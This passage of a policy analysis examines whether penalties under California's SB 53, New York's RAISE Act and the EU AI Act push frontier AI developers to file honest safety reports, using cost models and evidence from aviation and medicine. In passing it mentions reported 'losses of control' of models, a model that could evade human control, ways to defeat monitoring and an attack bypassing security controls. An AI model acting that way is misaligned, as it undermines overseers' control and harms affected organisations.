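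People learn much more from a withdrawal when it comes with a published explanation. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority published an order against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy for about four weeks. People could read the authority's reasons, which concerned privacy and the protection of children. Under the AI Act, the Commission could request a withdrawal without publishing its reasons.

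Withdrawing a model from Europe without explanation could also be risky. If the model remained available in the United States, hackers might guess that it had a serious flaw and try to find it. The Commission might therefore prefer to coordinate with the developer, which could fix the flaw everywhere before anyone announced the withdrawal.

Milder measures are harder to notice. If a developer limited a model to vetted customers, those who lost access would know, but nobody outside the company would notice if it restored monitoring inside its own offices.

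### The invented case after an EU decision

In version (a), the admitted lapse, an informal dialogue with the AI Office would produce no public document. If the Commission imposed a fine, its published decision would almost certainly give the dates of the lapse. The developer would struggle to show that the dates were still sensitive.

In version (b), suppose the developer repeats its false claim in answer to a formal request, and the Commission fines it. The decision would have to explain what the developer claimed and why it was untrue. The Commission could publish that explanation but remove any logs that showed how to defeat the monitoring.

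In version (c), the missing filing, the Commission would probably have no decision to publish. If it asked for information and the developer ignored the request, a published fine could reveal the refusal but not the lapse, which the Commission might still not know about.

In version (d), where the developer honestly reports a grave risk, the public would notice if the developer withdrew the model at the Commission's request. The Commission could also issue a warning about the danger, but the Act would not expressly require it to publish the request or the finding behind it. If the developer instead agreed to stronger safeguards for internal use, the public might never know the Commission had been involved.

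## Do the penalties give developers a reason to report honestly?

The penalties only partly encourage honest reporting. A fine of $1 million or $3 million is too small to change the decisions of a company that earns billions of dollars a year. It has more to fear from customers and investors who learn that it lied. The EU's maximum fine is large enough to matter by itself. But the European Commission can also demand expensive changes after an honest report, so a developer that finds a grave danger may have more reason to hide it from the Commission than from California or New York.

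### When is honesty cheaper than concealment?

A developer that admits a problem immediately faces legal fees, repairs, delays and perhaps a penalty. If it conceals the problem, it avoids all of these unless someone finds out. It then faces the same repairs and legal fees, a larger penalty, and whatever it loses because people no longer trust it.

On average, concealment costs the chance of detection multiplied by the total cost of getting caught. Honesty is therefore cheaper when the chance of detection is higher than:

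*cost of admitting the problem ÷ total cost of getting caught hiding it*

The table applies this to the invented six-week lapse in monitoring, comparing an admission (version a) with a lie (version b). The numbers are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works:

- Repairs, lawyers and delays cost $10 million whether the developer confesses or gets caught.
- The states impose their maximum penalties: $1 million for an admitted lapse, and $2 million in California or $4 million in New York for a lapse and a lie.
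- The Commission does not fine an admitted lapse, but fines a lie $60 million.

| Further losses if someone exposes the lie | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 79% | 14% |
| $100 million | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In California, reporting honestly costs a developer $11 million, and getting caught reporting dishonestly costs $12 million if exposure brings no other losses. Honesty is then cheaper only if the chance of detection is above 92%. If exposure would also cost the developer $100 million in lost business, a 10% chance of detection is enough to make honesty cheaper, and New York's higher penalty cap makes almost no difference.

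#### How likely is detection?

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that California has no systematic way to verify what developers claim. ARI expects enforcement only in fairly egregious cases, because it will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

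A lapse that many employees know about is hard to hide, even if each one is unlikely to report it. Suppose each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If five employees know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 5%. With 11 it passes 10%, and with 50 it is about 40%. Protecting whistleblowers may therefore encourage honest filing more than raising the fines would, but New York's final law has no whistleblower protections of its own.

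The person who writes the summary also has different interests from the company. New York's Penal Law makes it a crime to file a document with a public office knowing that it contains a false statement. A compliance officer might refuse to risk a conviction to save her employer $10 million.

#### What if the developer finds a grave danger?

In version (d), the developer finds that its model could evade human control. It risks little by reporting this honestly because the states lack power over dangerous models, although an Attorney General might still sue under an older law.

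The Commission could respond to the same report by requesting safeguards or a withdrawal. Suppose this would cost the developer $100 million, which it could avoid by lying in answer to a formal request. If a developer caught lying had to pay that $100 million plus a $60 million fine, and lost nothing else, honesty would be cheaper only if the chance of detection were above 63%. A $600 million fine would lower that threshold to 14%. Stronger powers to act on a report therefore need larger penalties for lying or a higher chance of detection.

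### How do the penalties compare with a developer's revenue?

OpenAI's chief financial officer said in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so actual revenue for 2025 was probably lower. The table uses $20 billion as a round figure. Its last column treats the 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported to California as 80 violations.

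| Law | Maximum for one violation | Time to earn that much | Maximum for 80 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 | 4 seconds | $200,000 per defendant |
| SB 53 | $1 million | 26 minutes | $80 million |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 79 minutes | $238 million |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 11 days | $600 million |

The last column shows the maximum penalties if all 80 incidents were violations. It is not a forecast, because many of them probably broke none of these laws, and the RAISE Act was not in force when they happened. The New York total is $1 million for the first violation plus $3 million for each of the other 79. It falls to $80 million if a court must find one violation before the higher cap applies. The EU figure does not rise with the number of incidents because its cap depends on turnover, assuming the Commission deals with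 all the incidents in one fine.

OpenAI's revenue has probably grown a lot since 2025. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the company's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. If turnover reached that level for a full year, the maximum EU fine would rise to $2.1 billion, while the state caps would stay the same.

The Unfair Competition Law has the smallest penalty per violation, but the total could be very large. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. The state had counted hundreds of thousands of misleading communications. A developer could face a similar number of violations if it misled many customers, but not if it sent a false summary that only one government office read.

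### Why did legislators lower the caps?

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have tied some penalties to the cost of the computing used to train a model. If the model caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, its developer could have been penalised up to 10% of that cost, or up to 30% for a repeat offence, according to a September 2025 analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million.

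SB 53 was a new attempt with smaller penalties. An earlier analysis by the same committee, from summer 2025, described the bill's penalty as "unspecified". A draft set the maximum at $10 million, and legislators had reduced it to $1 million by 5 September.

According to the committee's September analysis, the reduction was one of several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Business groups objected even to the $1 million cap and wanted penalties to deter real harm without punishing technical mistakes. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, defended the final version as "very light touch".

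It is unclear who proposed the lower figure. Wiener's spokesperson told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes followed discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, but the senator's staff could not say who had made particular edits (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*).

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with caps of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The final caps of $1 million and $3 million were a compromise. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* presents the amendment as a way to bring New York's law closer to California's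 and make compliance easier for companies that operate in both states.

Both states also gave up ways of checking developers' claims. California dropped independent audits, and New York dropped a rule that would have given its Attorney General unredacted safety plans. Lower fines and weaker checks both reduce the penalty a developer can expect for concealing information.

#### Are the sums trivial?

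SB 53 penalises developers for missing reports, false statements and broken promises, not for deaths. It is therefore misleading to measure the fine per life lost, as San Francisco Public Press did when it calculated that a $1 million fine for an event that killed 50 people would come to $20,000 per life. The victims' families could still sue for damages.

Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told the newspaper that even a low fine sends a message, because without any penalty companies would have "absolutely no reason to comply". That may be true of routine filing, since a quarterly summary takes little work to write and a company would gain almost nothing by risking a $1 million penalty to avoid it. The penalty is a much weaker incentive when a truthful summary would cost the company far more than the fine.

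Anthropic gave a different reason for supporting SB 53, warning legislators in a letter that competition could push developers to weaken their safety and disclosure programmes. If the law requires every large developer to disclose the same things, an honest company loses less to its rivals, but only if those rivals expect to get caught when they cheat.

### Do reputation and court orders matter more than fines?

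Research on other industries suggests that lying can cost a company far more than the legal penalty, depending on whom it deceives. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 American companies that regulators had accused of misstating their accounts. They estimated that damage to reputation cost these companies more than seven times as much as all their legal penalties.

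Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found a different pattern for polluters in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005). The companies' share values fell by about as much as their legal penalties, so there was little sign of damage to reputation. This is probably because investors stop trusting a company that lies to them, while the victims of pollution often do no business with the polluter.

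A lie to OES about catastrophic risk would mostly endanger strangers, as pollution does. But a business that gives AI agents access to its computers would want to know that the developer had lied about monitoring those agents. Investors would also care, and the largest developers depend heavily on them. AI companies in California attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times.

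So far there is little sign that customers have punished OpenAI for the Hugging Face attack. If the September report of its revenue is right, its business was still growing two months after it announced the attack. But OpenAI disclosed the attack itself, and customers might react more strongly to an incident that a company had hidden.

#### Court orders and the cost of safeguards

A court order can cost much more than a fine. OpenAI said that strengthening its testing after the attack had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), so an order requiring similar safeguards could be expensive. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the practices he is challenging.

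The threat of an order encourages honesty only if a developer that lies is more likely to receive one. If an honest report leads to the same order, the threat gives the developer another reason to stay quiet.

Bonta's lawsuit could encourage developers either to report honestly or to withhold information. OpenAI gave the state its count of more than 80 losses of control, and CBS News quoted Bonta using the number against the company. A rival might conclude that it should volunteer less information. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, and his suit does not name Anthropic or Meta, which disclosed intrusions of their own. He could give developers clearer guidance by explaining how much early and complete disclosure counts in a company's favour.

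### Do penalties and publicity make reports vaguer?

A developer can use vague wording to avoid either admitting a failure or lying about it. For example, it could write that monitoring "operated with some interruptions during the quarter". If the interruption lasted six weeks, that sentence might still be misleading, but it would be harder to prosecute than a claim that monitoring never stopped. Because a summary has no required contents, a careful lawyer has plenty of room to write this way.

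No research yet compares confidential AI filings made under different penalties. The closest evidence comes from aviation and medicine, where governments have spent decades trying to persuade people to report mistakes.

#### Aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to trust an agency that could also punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports the following year. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Accidents and crimes do not qualify.

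In 2001, a new Danish law required aviation staff to report safety incidents, kept their reports confidential, and protected them from punishment if they reported within 72 hours. Staff who failed to report could still face a penalty. Naviair, the country's air traffic control provider, received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50, which Naviair attributed to better reporting, not to more dangerous flying.

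Denmark's experience shows that a duty to report can work well alongside protection for those who comply. Because Denmark changed several rules at once, it is unclear whether confidentiality or immunity mattered more. California and New York have adopted the duty, the confidentiality and the penalty for failing to report, but not the immunity.

#### Medicine

Joel Weissman and colleagues surveyed the leaders of 203 American hospitals for *Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems* (2005). 69% of the leaders thought that a mandatory system without confidentiality would discourage staff from reporting incidents even inside the hospital, and 79% thought it would encourage lawsuits. The survey measured only opinions, and hospital leaders have an obvious interest in secrecy.

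Confidentiality does not guarantee good reporting either. In 2012, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found that hospitals' internal systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often did not realise that an event was reportable. Frontier developers could make the same mistake because the states define a critical safety incident narrowly.

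Honesty may also harm organisations less than they fear. The University of Michigan's hospitals began to admit errors to patients and offer compensation where the hospital was at fault. A 2010 study by Allen Kachalia and colleagues found that the rate of new lawsuits then fell by about two-thirds, though claims may have been falling across Michigan for other reasons.

Most of this evidence concerns individual pilots, controllers and nurses. A frontier developer has lawyers to review its reports, so it can judge its legal risk much better than an individual can. It may therefore respond more to a promise of leniency, provided the promise is in writing.

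#### Does any of the three laws reward self-reporting?

None of the laws guarantees a lower penalty to a developer that reports its own violation. Judges and the Commission may take an admission into account, but the developer cannot know in advance how much it will help.

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 how a discounted fine can encourage self-reporting without weakening deterrence. A company with a 10% chance of being caught and fined $10 million faces an expected fine of $1 million. If the government charges companies that confess slightly less than $1 million, they have a reason to come forward, but breaking the rule is barely cheaper than before.

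A low cap leaves little room for such a discount. With a 10% chance of detection and a $1 million maximum, the expected penalty for concealment is at most $100,000. A developer that confesses should pay less than that, but the saving would be too small to outweigh the legal fees and publicity. To reward honesty, a state would probably have to raise its maximum for concealment first. It could also promise not to seek any penalty for a lapse that a developer reports and fixes promptly.

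### Do the laws encourage weak promises?

A developer can avoid having to report broken commitments by making fewer of them. ARI argues that a company could comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework that says, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. The company could also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version of the framework.

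This is a serious weakness, but the company would have to publicly justify any material change to its framework, and customers, journalists and employees can compare the framework with those of other developers. A company that said it did not monitor its models would attract a lot of attention.

Developers have a stronger temptation to make vague commitments. OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex by pointing to unclear wording in its own framework. A lawyer who has watched that dispute would probably advise a developer to replace "we will monitor continuously" with "we will use monitoring appropriate to the risk". The second promise takes less work to keep, is much harder to break, and leaves OES with less to compare a confidential summary with.

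A rule that sets minimum safeguards would remove much of this incentive. The EU already requires developers of the most capable models to mitigate systemic risks whatever their frameworks say, so an empty promise protects them less there.

### What could weaken the threat of enforcement?

#### Federal preemption

A federal law could override the state laws, which is called preemption. In 2025, members of Congress proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which failed in July, and then proposed a similar provision in a defence bill. The Federal Communications Commission also asked whether telecommunications law allowed it to preempt state AI laws. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General, 2025) reports that Bonta and 23 other attorneys general replied that the agency had no such power.

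President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected the agencies to argue that laws like the RAISE Act compel companies to speak or burden trade between states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains enforceable unless Congress or a court intervenes. The uncertainty could still encourage a developer to resist a lawsuit for longer.

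OpenAI wants a single national system. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* proposes that the federal government lead the testing of the most advanced models, to prevent harm instead of relying mainly on accountability afterwards. Federal tests could expose a false filing that a state would never detect. If Congress instead copied SB 53 and barred the states from doing more, it would keep the low penalty and the lack of verification, and put them in a federal law that is much harder to amend. ARI opposes using SB 53 as the federal standard partly for that reason.

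#### xAI v. Bonta

A lawsuit over another California law could affect how far the state can compel AI companies to disclose information. Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law violates its First Amendment right to free speech and takes its trade secrets without compensation.

In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Reason's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the disclosures are commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. Courts protect commercial speech less than other speech. He also found xAI's description of its trade secrets too general, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published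 their summaries, as Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit* also notes, so xAI had to explain why it could not.

xAI appealed. At a hearing on 18 November, the judges seemed sceptical of its case and mentioned recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. Questions at a hearing do not always predict the ruling.

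Even a clear victory for California would not settle whether SB 53 is constitutional, because a list of training data is mostly factual, while in a framework a company explains what it thinks about catastrophic risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the same appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and other controversial content. A frontier developer could argue that SB 53 similarly compels it to give opinions on a disputed subject. The state would reply that developers can describe their own safety practices without adopting the government's views.

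Judge Bernal's main argument fits the confidential filings poorly, because they do not help customers choose a product. But the filings also do not force a company to speak to the public, and governments routinely require businesses to file private reports.

Keeping the reports confidential should also help the states defend against a trade-secret claim. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the government may have to compensate a company for disclosing trade secrets that the company submitted under a legal promise of confidentiality. A developer would therefore have a stronger claim if a state published its secrets than if the state only required it to file them.

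#### Staff and political will

Mondaq argues that AB 2013's force depends on whether the Attorney General has enough AI expertise and is willing to use it. The same is true of SB 53. A false summary may look convincing to anyone who cannot interpret monitoring logs. New York's enforcement teams are still recruiting, and only about 40 people at the EU's AI Office work on AI safety. Because so few companies have to file, a few good technical investigators could make false reports more likely to be detected across the industry.

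California also has a financial reason to enforce its law leniently. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI investment helped turn the state's multibillion-dollar deficit into a surplus. This did not stop Attorney General Bonta from suing OpenAI in the most prominent case, but it might matter more for a small violation that the public doesn't know about.

### Would OpenAI's proposal make SB 53 stronger?

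On 21 August 2026, a month after announcing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* also quotes its request for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

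The proposal would address a gap in SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) relays a Politico report that the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. A legal duty to monitor would apply even to a developer that promised very little in its framework. It would also produce logs that could later be used to show that a confidential summary was false.

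But OpenAI's published request did not include higher fines, independent audits or credit for self-reporting. A developer would still mostly monitor itself and decide what to tell the state. For the new rule to improve reporting, legislators would also need to require developers to disclose the incidents their monitoring found.

Critics questioned OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost of more safety staff and technology could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the safeguards might also be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom in 2025 that young companies often cannot afford such costs. The concern is weaker as long as SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

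Accounts differ on how far OpenAI has changed its position. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that it also lobbied against SB 53. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom asked for consistent national rules without naming SB 53, and calls the shift a change of emphasis. Nathan Calvin, who followed the company's lobbying, found its claim to support the law "a little funny" but welcomed the request, which he thought would help policymakers understand that a model can be dangerous before release.

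OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session. Neither Newsom's office nor Wiener's spokesperson answered Politico's questions about it. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models during training if the law stayed the same.
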